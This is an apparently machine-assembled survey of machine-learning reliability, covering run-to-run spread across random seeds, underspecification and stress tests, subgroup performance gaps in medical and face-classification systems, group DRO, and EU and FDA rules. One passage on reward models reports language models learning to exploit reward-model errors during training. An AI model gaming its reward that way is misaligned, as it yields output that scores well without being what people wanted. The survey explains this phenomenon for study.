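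Faster hardware is unlikely to remove the problem. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the noise in their field comes from experiments with 40-year-old video games and simple simulated robots, and that researchers move to more demanding benchmarks as computing power grows. The number of runs they have the computing power to complete stays small.

A second training run is usually infeasible for the largest models, so the objection holds for them. But a single run still cannot support the same claim as thirty runs. A developer who claims that a new training method caused an improvement needs other evidence, such as repeated runs at a smaller scale, along with an argument that the result carries over to the larger scale.

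## The view that spread under new conditions shows what training left undecided

On a second view, the spread between training runs shows which parts of a model's behaviour its training left to chance. Runs with the same score on an ordinary test set can differ by tens of points on data unlike their training data. The error-bar view instead treats run-to-run spread as noise that researchers should average away.

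In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave differently elsewhere. They look for these differences with stress tests, which evaluate models on data chosen to probe behaviour that the ordinary test set does not check.

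### More unknowns than equations

D'Amour and colleagues compare the situation to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, the equation w₁ + w₂ = 1 has infinitely many solutions and provides no basis for choosing among them.

A very small model can have the same problem. Suppose it predicts a disease by computing w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is a real sign of the disease and x₂ is an incidental mark on the image. In the training data the two always occur together, so x₁, x₂ and the correct answer y are all 1 for sick patients and all 0 for healthy ones. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give perfect predictions. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the weight's own feature:

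$$\Delta w_1 = -\eta\,(\hat{y}-y)\,x_1, \qquad \Delta w_2 = -\eta\,(\hat{y}-y)\,x_2$$

where ŷ is the prediction and η the step size. Since x₁ equals x₂, both weights always change by the same amount. Training brings their sum to 1 but never alters their difference, which stays where the random seed put it. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8).

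Both models are perfect on any test set drawn from the same source. For a patient with the sign but not the mark, the first model outputs 0.7 and the second 0.2, so with a cut-off of 0.5 only the first detects the disease. More data from the same source would not help distinguish the models, but a few training examples with the sign and no mark would, because only the weights (1, 0) fit both these and the original data.

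D'Amour and colleagues also give an example from epidemiology. In the standard model of an epidemic, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not β and D separately. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, β = 0.4 with D = 5 fits as well as β = 0.3 with D = 10. Yet the model predicts that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and 30% with the second. A fitting program that starts from random values may return either pair.

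### When every run learns the same wrong rule

Models also fail for what D'Amour and colleagues call structural reasons. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that used surgeons' ink marks to predict malignancy. If doctors tend to mark suspicious moles, the ink predicts cancer in the collected images, including the test set. A run that ignored the ink would score worse, so every well-trained run should learn to use it.

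Retraining does not reveal a structural failure, because every run makes the same mistake. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* adds that behaviour can still vary between training runs after developers have dealt with the known structural problems.

The two failures also differ in how they can be fixed. In the ink case, the required behaviour conflicts with the ordinary score, so the developer has to change the data or accept lower accuracy on the old test. In an underspecified pipeline, some models behave as required and score as well as the others, so the developer can choose one of them without losing ordinary accuracy, if there is a way to identify it.

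### Retraining with only the seed changed

D'Amour and colleagues train several models from one pipeline, changing only the random seed. They check that the models' ordinary scores are practically equal, then compare the models on stress tests. If the models differ much more on the stress tests, the ordinary score did not determine the behaviour those tests measure. A small spread is weaker evidence that it did, because changing the seed produces only some of the equally good models that the pipeline could return.

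"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results for 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. Their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The copies were also tested on ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet test photographs with artificial damage such as blur or added brightness. On strongly pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. Sampling noise cannot explain this, since it would be at most 0.22 points with 50,000 independent test images.

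Among the 50 models, accuracy on ordinary photographs had no clear correlation with accuracy on pixelated ones, although the two often rise together across different network designs. A developer who kept the model that scored best on ordinary photographs would therefore have no reason to expect it to do well on pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models performed similarly on the ordinary test set but varied more on the new camera's photographs. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the situation is realistic because clinics buy new cameras. A test across skin types showed a similar pattern.

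Versions of BERT with nearly the same scores on the ordinary test differed in how closely their answers followed gender stereotypes about occupations. The test did not measure this, so a developer could not have known from the scores that one version relied on stereotypes more than another.

The pattern also appears in recent speech models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition system with six random seeds on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. On held-out LibriSpeech recordings, the six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, another collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice. With a language model four times as large, the error rates from three seeds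 differed by up to 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

Part of the increase might come from Common Voice being harder, since error rates have more room to differ when they are high. Ginjala and colleagues checked this by dividing each standard deviation by the average error rate on the same test. The result was 1.1% for easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% for hard ones and 18.6% for Common Voice. They conclude that difficulty explains part of the increase and the change of domain explains most of it.

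### One hundred copies of BERT

In the best-known example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Only the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer differed between runs. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs.

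McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often works on MNLI but fails when the words change places. Random guessing scores 50% on HANS. The table shows four of the thirty types of sentence pair in HANS.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Does it follow? | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
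|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | No | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | No | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| The tourists by the actor called the authors. | The tourists called the authors. | Yes | 98% | 100% | 100% |

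In the first two rows, the seed determined how well the model did, although even the best run was far from reliable. Nearly every run got the passive sentences in the third row wrong, which looks like a structural failure caused by either the training data or the pretrained weights that all the runs shared. In the last row, the shortcut happens to give the right answer. The spread is tiny in both the third and last rows, so a small spread on a stress test is reassuring only if the average is good.

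McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit the data equally well, and that small accidents determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up study of the same 100 models that supports this. The study compared models that handled word order fairly well with those that relied on the shortcut, and found that the two groups lay in separate basins, regions of low error with higher error between them.

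McCoy and colleagues propose two remedies, a model design that favours the right kind of rule from the start and training data that covers more kinds of sentence. They also guess that the models would vary even more if pretraining were repeated with different seeds.

### Ten seeds and a mathematical proof

In safety-critical uses, engineers sometimes want a proof that small disturbances cannot change a model's answer. A program called a verifier tries to prove, for a given image, that no change of up to ε in each pixel would alter the label. Certified robustness is the share of test images for which it succeeds.

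Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and ran a leading verifier on 100 images for each. Accuracy averaged 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At ε = 0.007, certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the best and worst models were 83 points apart. When they repeated the experiment with networks trained to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation of certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε.

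Two features of the experiment make the contrast with accuracy look larger. Le and Cao stopped each training run when it reached a fixed accuracy, so the spread in accuracy was small by design. The average share of certified digits also falls steeply, from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points could therefore arise if the disturbance that the models tolerate varied by only about 0.001, or 14% of ε. A moderate difference in robustness produces a large difference in the score because the cut-off lies where the certified share falls most steeply. The verifier also stops after five minutes per image, so a missing proof does not mean that a harmful disturbance exists.

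Still, an engineer who needs a guarantee at ε = 0.007 would get very different results depending on which of the ten models they used. Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers that claimed to improve certified robustness by 2 to 10 points, and found that none reported confidence intervals.

### Testing the behaviour that matters

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers have to test required behaviour directly. If a clinic needs a model that works with several cameras, the developer should test it on images from each of them. The result applies only to the model tested, so the developer has to run these stress tests again after retraining, even if the ordinary score is unchanged.

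These differences between seeds also mean that claiming one model is better than another requires more evidence, as *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates for medical imaging.

A developer who has a stress test can use it to choose among runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 50 runs is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. For the pixelated photographs, this would be a gain of 5.4 points with no loss of ordinary accuracy, but the developer would have to train 50 models. Le and Cao object that this makes the seed one more setting to tune, and that a large gain from a lucky seed is little reason to believe the model has learned the underlying structure. Their objection matters less to someone who needs one working model and can check it on fresh data, since a proof or test result applies to that model however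 the developer found it.

The alternative is to constrain training so that fewer undesirable solutions fit. In the small model above, examples that separated the real sign from the incidental mark did this. Ginjala and colleagues offer some evidence from practice. When they increased the training data from 460 to 960 hours and included more varied recordings, the seed had less influence on most of their measures of differences between groups of speakers. Increasing the data from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had instead made the seed more influential. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity, but a further experiment to separate the two was inconclusive.

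A third option is to combine several runs. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds for each. The reward models' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of between 0.3 and 1.2 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds were used to pick the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, which fits McCoy and colleagues' guess about pretraining.

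Using a reward model exposes it to new conditions. Developers train a language model to get high scores from the reward model, so the language model gradually produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, including answers that exploit its errors. In an experiment with summaries, scores from different reward models increasingly diverged as this training went on. Combining five reward models reduced the exploitation, more so when they had different pretraining seeds, but did not remove the errors that all five shared. For example, assistants trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats. Combining runs therefore helps with underspecification but not with structural failures.

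### Are the stress tests chosen to show spread?

A researcher who tries enough stress tests will probably find one on which the runs differ. In the ImageNet experiment, the models varied far more on pixelated photographs than on brightened ones or on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The 2.4-point figure is therefore an extreme result and does not show how much such models generally vary under new conditions. A fair test has to be based on the intended use, so a developer whose cameras never produce heavily pixelated images can ignore that result.

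The way in which researchers build a test also affects the spread. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several language models ten times each and split the variance of accuracy into two parts. If Cᵢ is 1 when a model answers question i correctly and 0 otherwise, then for N questions

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

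The first part is what would remain if the answers varied independently. The second grows when many answers change together from run to run. Researchers often write stress tests by filling words into templates, which produces many near-copies of one question, and the answers to these tend to change together. In the extreme case, the score on a thousand copies varies as much as the score on a single question. The table gives the results for BERT.

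| Test set | Construction | Standard deviation of accuracy | If answers varied independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | ordinary test | 0.24 points | 0.18 points |
| EQUATE, natural part | real-world text | 0.66 points | 0.59 points |
| EQUATE, synthetic part | rules | 3.47 points | 0.31 points |
| HANS | templates | 1.51 points | 0.10 points |
| Numerical stress test | rules | 3.76 points | 0.33 points |

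The large spreads come almost entirely from answers that change together. HANS has 30,000 questions and the MNLI test about 9,800, so by these figures a single answer was about equally unstable on both. The differences between runs are still real, because a model that has failed to learn a rule will get all the questions about it wrong at once. But the spread depends partly on how many different templates the researchers wrote, so comparing it with the spread on an ordinary test set can be misleading.

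There is also a limit to what a developer gains by choosing a run on one stress test. Suppose that the scores on two tests have a correlation of ρ across runs and that both are normally distributed. The run with the best score out of n on the first test will then have an expected advantage on the second of

$$\rho \, m_n \, \sigma_2$$

where σ₂ is the standard deviation on the second test and m_n is the average height of the best of n draws in standard deviations, 2.25 for 50 runs. With ρ = 0.2, the advantage is less than half a standard deviation. D'Amour and colleagues found that correlations between different stress tests were often weak, so a model that copes well with one kind of new condition may be no better than average on another.

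Zhou and colleagues used 80% of a stress test's questions to choose which checkpoint to keep from each training run, then tested that checkpoint on the remaining 20%. On the numerical test, average accuracy rose from 41.1% to 48.2% and the standard deviation fell from 3.49 to 2.64 points. On another test, average accuracy rose from 59.9% to 66.0%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 0.88 to 2.70 points. Selection can therefore improve average accuracy without making the pipeline more predictable.

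Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and checked whether the models with the most certified images in one half also had the most in the other. For the digits, the correlation was at least 0.966 at every value of ε. For the Mars images, it was between 0.31 and 0.83, and they warn that a lucky seed may lose its advantage on new data. But with only ten models, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.79, so the weakest result may be partly due to chance. Both halves also came from the same collection of images, so even the strong correlation for the digits is little evidence of how the chosen model would do with different handwriting.

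## The view that differences between subgroups matter most

On a third view, differences between subgroups matter more for reliability than spread between runs, because a pipeline can have high average accuracy and almost no such spread while every model it produces fails the same group of people.

Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of all patients, and for 60% of the rest. Its average accuracy is 91.5%. Out of 1,000 patients, it is wrong about 45 of the 900 in the large group and 40 of the 100 in the small one. If ten training runs all give these figures, the run-to-run spread is zero, yet someone in the small group is eight times as likely to get a wrong answer as someone in the large group. The gap between groups can also vary between runs, as in the speech models of Ginjala and colleagues, where the random seed influenced the measured differences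 between groups of speakers.

The average also changes little when accuracy in the small group changes. If that accuracy fell from 60% to 50%, the average would drop by one point, and a gain of 1.2 points in the large group would more than offset the drop. A developer who picks the model with the best average would then choose the one that is less accurate for the small group.

### Three commercial programs and 1,270 politicians

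In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the China-based company Face++, that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. The two existing collections of faces they examined were poorly suited to the audit because 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in them had lighter skin, and only 4.4% and 7.4% were darker-skinned women.

They therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and their countries' populations are towards opposite ends of the skin colour range. A dermatologist gave each face one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The table shows the error rates from April and May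 2017.

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but between 61% and 72% of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, normally the share of a program's positive verdicts that are correct. But the group error rates for Microsoft and IBM, weighted by group size, average to the overall error rates, so each group's rate is best read as the share of that group that the program got wrong.

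Results by skin type alone would have been misleading. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, yet it was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on any other group. IBM's program was the only one that reported confidence scores, and its scores were lowest for darker-skinned women. A cautious user could have sent the low-scoring cases to a person.

Buolamwini and Gebru used the 437 South African politicians, whose photographs were of consistent quality, to check whether differences in photography explained the result. The European photographs tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses. Among the South Africans, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else, although this set included only 27 lighter-skinned women. The cause is less clear, but darker skin may go along with facial features or styles of dress and hair that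 were rare in the training data, which the companies did not disclose.

The audit covered one version of each program, so it does not directly show how much results vary between training runs. But the three companies built their programs separately, and all three programs did worst on the same group, which suggests that a different random seed would not have solved the problem.

### Groups that nobody labelled

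An audit of this kind requires every face to be labelled with a skin type. In medical images, the group on which a model fails often has no label. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and need different treatment. If a model misses one of the rarer kinds, its overall score for lung cancer may still be high.

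Their most striking example concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest. The model came from a public reproduction of a well-known system, and its data set contained 112,120 chest X-rays labeled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. He then recorded whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain.

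Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, the overall score mostly reflected patients who had already been treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, who may die if nobody spots the condition. Retraining would probably not help, because the drain is a misleading cue, like the surgeons' ink in D'Amour and colleagues' skin cancer example.

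A model can also do worse on rare and subtle cases without using any such shortcut. A model for finding hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of 643 fractures. It detected only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that the radiologist called subtle. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but about 7 of the 12 that the model missed.

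A low subgroup score can also come from bad labels. On MURA, a set of X-rays of limbs and joints labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a model's AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. When a radiologist checked the images, only 60% of those with this disease were labelled "abnormal". Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore have been correct. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this gap matters much clinically, because joint degeneration is rarely an important or unexpected finding.

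### Choosing groups and metrics

A subgroup analysis starts with a list of attributes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, suggests one in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The FDA recommends analysing results by patient sex, age, race and ethnicity, and by features of the disease, clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. Where relevant, the analysis should also cover the user's level of skill.

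The list of subgroups needs a limit, because every imperfect model has zero accuracy on the group of cases it gets wrong. A group is useful only if someone can identify its members without knowing the model's errors. Choosing the groups in advance also stops a developer from reporting only those on which the model does well. The FDA draft therefore includes the subgroup plan in the study's statistical analysis plan.

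The next step is to combine attributes, because groups that look equal on each attribute separately can differ when attributes are combined. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for older women and younger men and 75% accurate for older men and younger women, and all four groups are the same size. Accuracy is then 85% for women, men, older people and younger people alike. But combining attributes can leave few people in each group. Two sexes, four age bands, six skin types and five hospitals make 240 groups, so a test set of 10,000 people has an average of about 42 in each. With groups this small, sampling noise makes the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups look larger than it is.

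The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of groups. Accuracy is a poor guide when a disease is rare. In a group where 5% are ill, a model that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate, but its false negative rate, the share of sick people it misses, is 100%. Another metric is calibration. A model is calibrated for a group if its predicted risks match how often the disease occurs, so that about 30% of the members given a 30% risk are ill. Suppose a model gives everyone in two equally large groups a 30% risk, but 40% of one group and 20% of the other are ill. The model is calibrated overall but not for either group.

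A model can also perform equally well on two groups by some metrics and very differently by others. Suppose a test is used on two groups of 1,000 people, with 400 sick people in one and 100 in the other. In each group, it detects 80% of the sick people, and 80% of its positive results are correct. It then wrongly flags 80 of the 600 healthy people in the first group (about 13%) and 20 of the 900 in the second (about 2%).

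| | Sick | Correct alarms | False alarms | Healthy | Share of healthy people with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 400 | 320 | 80 | 600 | 13.3% |
| Group 2 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 900 | 2.2% |

The two groups have the same rate of missed cases and the same share of correct alarms, but a healthy person in Group 1 is six times as likely to get a false alarm. No adjustment can make all three figures equal unless the disease is equally common in both groups or the test raises no false alarms. The developer therefore has to decide which error does the most harm. For pneumothorax it is a missed case, because the patient goes untreated, while for a test that leads to risky surgery it may be a false alarm.

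### Searching for unknown groups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding unlabeled groups. In schema completion, experts list the important variants of a condition in advance and label the test images accordingly, as in the hip fracture study. This takes a lot of work and misses any variant the experts did not think of. Error auditing, which revealed the chest drains, starts from the model's mistakes. It is quicker, but it depends on someone noticing a pattern, and a rare group may produce too few mistakes to show one.

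The third method is automatic. Just before its output, a neural network represents each image as a list of numbers. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, an algorithm that clusters similar lists, on all test images with the same label, then looked for pairs of clusters with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a radiologist comparing the two would have had a strong hint that the errors were related to drains. On MURA, the method barely separated the images showing degenerative disease, which made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other.

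*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that clustering can fail because training encourages a network to ignore features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. The network's internal numbers may then contain little trace of the group the developer is looking for. This argument has a limit, because a network that kept no trace of the machine would have the same error rate on every machine's images of a given condition. But a trace can be strong enough to cause errors and still too weak to form a separate cluster.

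Sorting by recorded attributes does not help with such groups either, because hospitals do not record every detail of how they acquire an image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* also reports that programs built to flag unusual images catch extreme cases but are worse at detecting subtle changes that still lower accuracy. When a subgroup analysis finds no gap, that result therefore applies only to the groups someone was able to define.

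### Equal scores and levelling down

There are several ways to summarise the differences between group scores. The table compares five models on the same patients, with 90% in the large group and 10% in the small one. The standard deviation weights each group by its size.

| Model | Large group | Small group | Average | Standard deviation between groups | Best-to-worst gap | Worst-group accuracy |
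|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 10.5 points | 35 points | 60% |
| Levelled down | 60% | 60% | 60.0% | 0 points | 0 points | 60% |
| Worse for both | 65% | 55% | 64.0% | 3.0 points | 10 points | 55% |
| Better for both | 99% | 64% | 95.5% | 10.5 points | 35 points | 64% |
| Traded | 92% | 75% | 90.3% | 5.1 points | 17 points | 75% |

The levelled-down model is the best of the five by standard deviation or gap. A developer could produce it from the original by reversing 39% of the answers for the large group, which would add 315 errors per 1,000 patients and help nobody. Making one group worse off without benefiting another is called levelling down, and here it improves the score on both measures. The third model also scores better than the original on both, although it is worse for both groups, while the fourth is better for both groups but scores no better than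 the original.

Worst-group accuracy avoids the second mistake, since it ranks the third model below the original and the fourth above it. But it does not penalise levelling down, because the original and the levelled-down model both score 60%. A developer therefore needs to report each group's score alongside worst-group accuracy, or at least the average.

The standard deviation is also hardly affected by small groups. If the small group made up 1% of patients instead of 10%, the same 35-point gap would give a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. The variance of individual results has a similar weakness. With correct answers scored as 1 and wrong answers as 0, the original model's results have a variance of 0.078. The difference between the groups accounts for only 0.011 of that, or 14%, even though 47% of all errors occur in the small group.

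None of these measures shows how much of a gap the developer could remove. Subtle fractures are harder to see than displaced ones, so even an excellent model would be less accurate on them. Comparing the model's accuracy with doctors' accuracy on each group would help to show whether a gap comes from hard cases or a bad model. The gap still matters to a patient with a subtle fracture, but a second scan may be a more sensible response than more training.

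### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the worst group into training itself. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss is a penalty for a wrong or hesitant prediction. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

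$$\text{ordinary: } \min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta), \qquad \text{group DRO: } \min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here θ is the network's weights, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and n_g is the number of training examples in group g. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on 99% of the examples and 2.0 on the other 1%, while a second model has losses of 0.2 and 0.5 on the same two groups. The first model is better by the standard of ordinary training, because its average loss is 0.119 instead of 0.203. The second is better under group DRO, because its worst group loss is 0.5 instead of 2.0.

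The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step, it raises the weights of groups with high losses and then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted total. Training this way also offers some protection if the mix of groups changes later, because the loss on any mix is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest of them.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with misleading cues. Waterbirds is a set of composite images in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. The second task is to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. The third task uses MNLI, the sentence pairs on which McCoy and colleagues trained BERT. Contradictory pairs often contain words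 such as "never", so a model may rely on those words to predict a contradiction.

At first the method achieved little. Large networks can fit every training example almost perfectly, so every group's training loss is close to zero and the new objective has nothing left to improve. Worst-group accuracy on test images from CelebA was 41.1% with either method, and on MNLI it rose only from 65.7% to 66.4%. The exception was Waterbirds, where it rose from 60.0% to 76.9%.

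Sagawa and colleagues then stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by ending training early or by penalising large weights at 1,000 or 10,000 times the usual strength. A network that cannot fit all the data makes errors on some of it, and group DRO controls how those errors are spread across the groups. The table compares ordinary training at default settings with group DRO and early stopping.

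| Data set | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With ordinary training, early stopping lowered worst-group accuracy, to 6.7% on Waterbirds, because a network trained for the best average loses accuracy on the rarest group first. Penalising large weights worked about as well as early stopping on the two image tasks but did not help on MNLI.

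The worst group improves a great deal in the table, so the gains are not a case of levelling down, but the model makes more errors on other people. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training photographs. If the test photographs have the same mix, then in every 1,000 photographs group DRO classifies about 4 more blond men correctly but makes about 34 more errors on everyone else, raising the total number of errors from 52 to 82. This tradeoff looks bad for classifying hair colour, but it might be good if the 4 were patients with an untreated pneumothorax and the 34 were false alarms that a doctor could quickly dismiss.

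Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding an allowance of C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a setting the developer tunes. A group of 56 examples gets ten times the allowance of a group of 5,600, so training gives it more weight.

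Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, though not for the cases the model is later used on. It could not have helped with the chest drains until someone had noticed them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes later methods that need fewer group labels. Some give more weight to examples that are hard for the model, and others retrain only the last layer. But *Beyond Metadata* argues that these methods still assume the developer can find out which groups matter, even though the attributes hospitals record often do not match the groups on which a model fails. Giving more weight to hard examples is also risky when labels are unreliable. On MURA, many images of joint disease would look hard only because their labels were wrong, and the extra weight would train the model to reproduce those errors.

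### What regulators ask for

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places duties on providers of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a system's instructions must state its expected accuracy, the metrics used and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect the result. "When appropriate", they must also describe its performance for the specific people or groups on whom customers will use it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle.

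Article 13 requires providers to inform customers, but it sets no limit on the gap between groups. A provider could comply by disclosing that its system is 95% accurate for one group and 60% for another. Customers could then decide whether to use it for the second group, which they could not do if they saw only the 91.5% average. The words "when appropriate" also leave room for dispute over which groups a provider has to report. Article 10 covers the data. According to the law firm CMS's summary, the training, validation and test data must be sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties, where applicable, for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used.

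These duties do not apply yet. The timetable changed in July 2026, and an online copy of *Article 13* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the FDA's draft guidance recommends subgroup analysis because, as in the worked example above, good results in some groups can mask poor results in others when the analysis covers only the whole population. It adds that the risk is greater if data from different groups come from different hospitals, because a model may then learn features of the hospital instead of the disease. A device that performs poorly in a group could be unsafe for its members, which may narrow the population for which the manufacturer can market it. Narrowing the population avoids levelling down, since nobody else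 gets a worse device, but it leaves the excluded group without one.

The FDA draft also includes an example of a model card, a short document that describes a model and how well it performs. The draft's recommendations are not binding, and the agency has not yet finalised them. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the final version was among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months.

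Rules for medical devices based on generative AI are at an earlier stage. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper from August that proposes testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first on benchmarks, then with confirmation in clinical use. The discussion paper sets no requirements for now.

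The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers can also change a device after approval without a new application, if the changes follow a plan the agency has approved and the device remains safe and effective. A manufacturer that retrains its model under such a plan should repeat the subgroup analysis each time, even if overall accuracy is unchanged, because Zhuang and colleagues found that accuracy on a subgroup can vary much more between training runs than overall accuracy does.

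## The view that disagreement between equally accurate models makes decisions arbitrary

Even if a model is equally accurate for every subgroup, another training run may change which people in each subgroup it gets wrong. Suppose a bank trains two models, differing only in their random seed, to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. Each model misjudges 100 of the same 1,000 applicants, and they never misjudge the same person. Both are 90% accurate, so accuracy doesn't vary between the runs, but the results for 200 applicants depend on which model the bank keeps. People who hold this view argue that the bank treats those 200 arbitrarily, because neither model is better and the random seed determined their results.

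Two models with 90% accuracy can disagree on at most 20% of cases. If the bank's models shared half their errors, their disagreement rate would fall to 10%.

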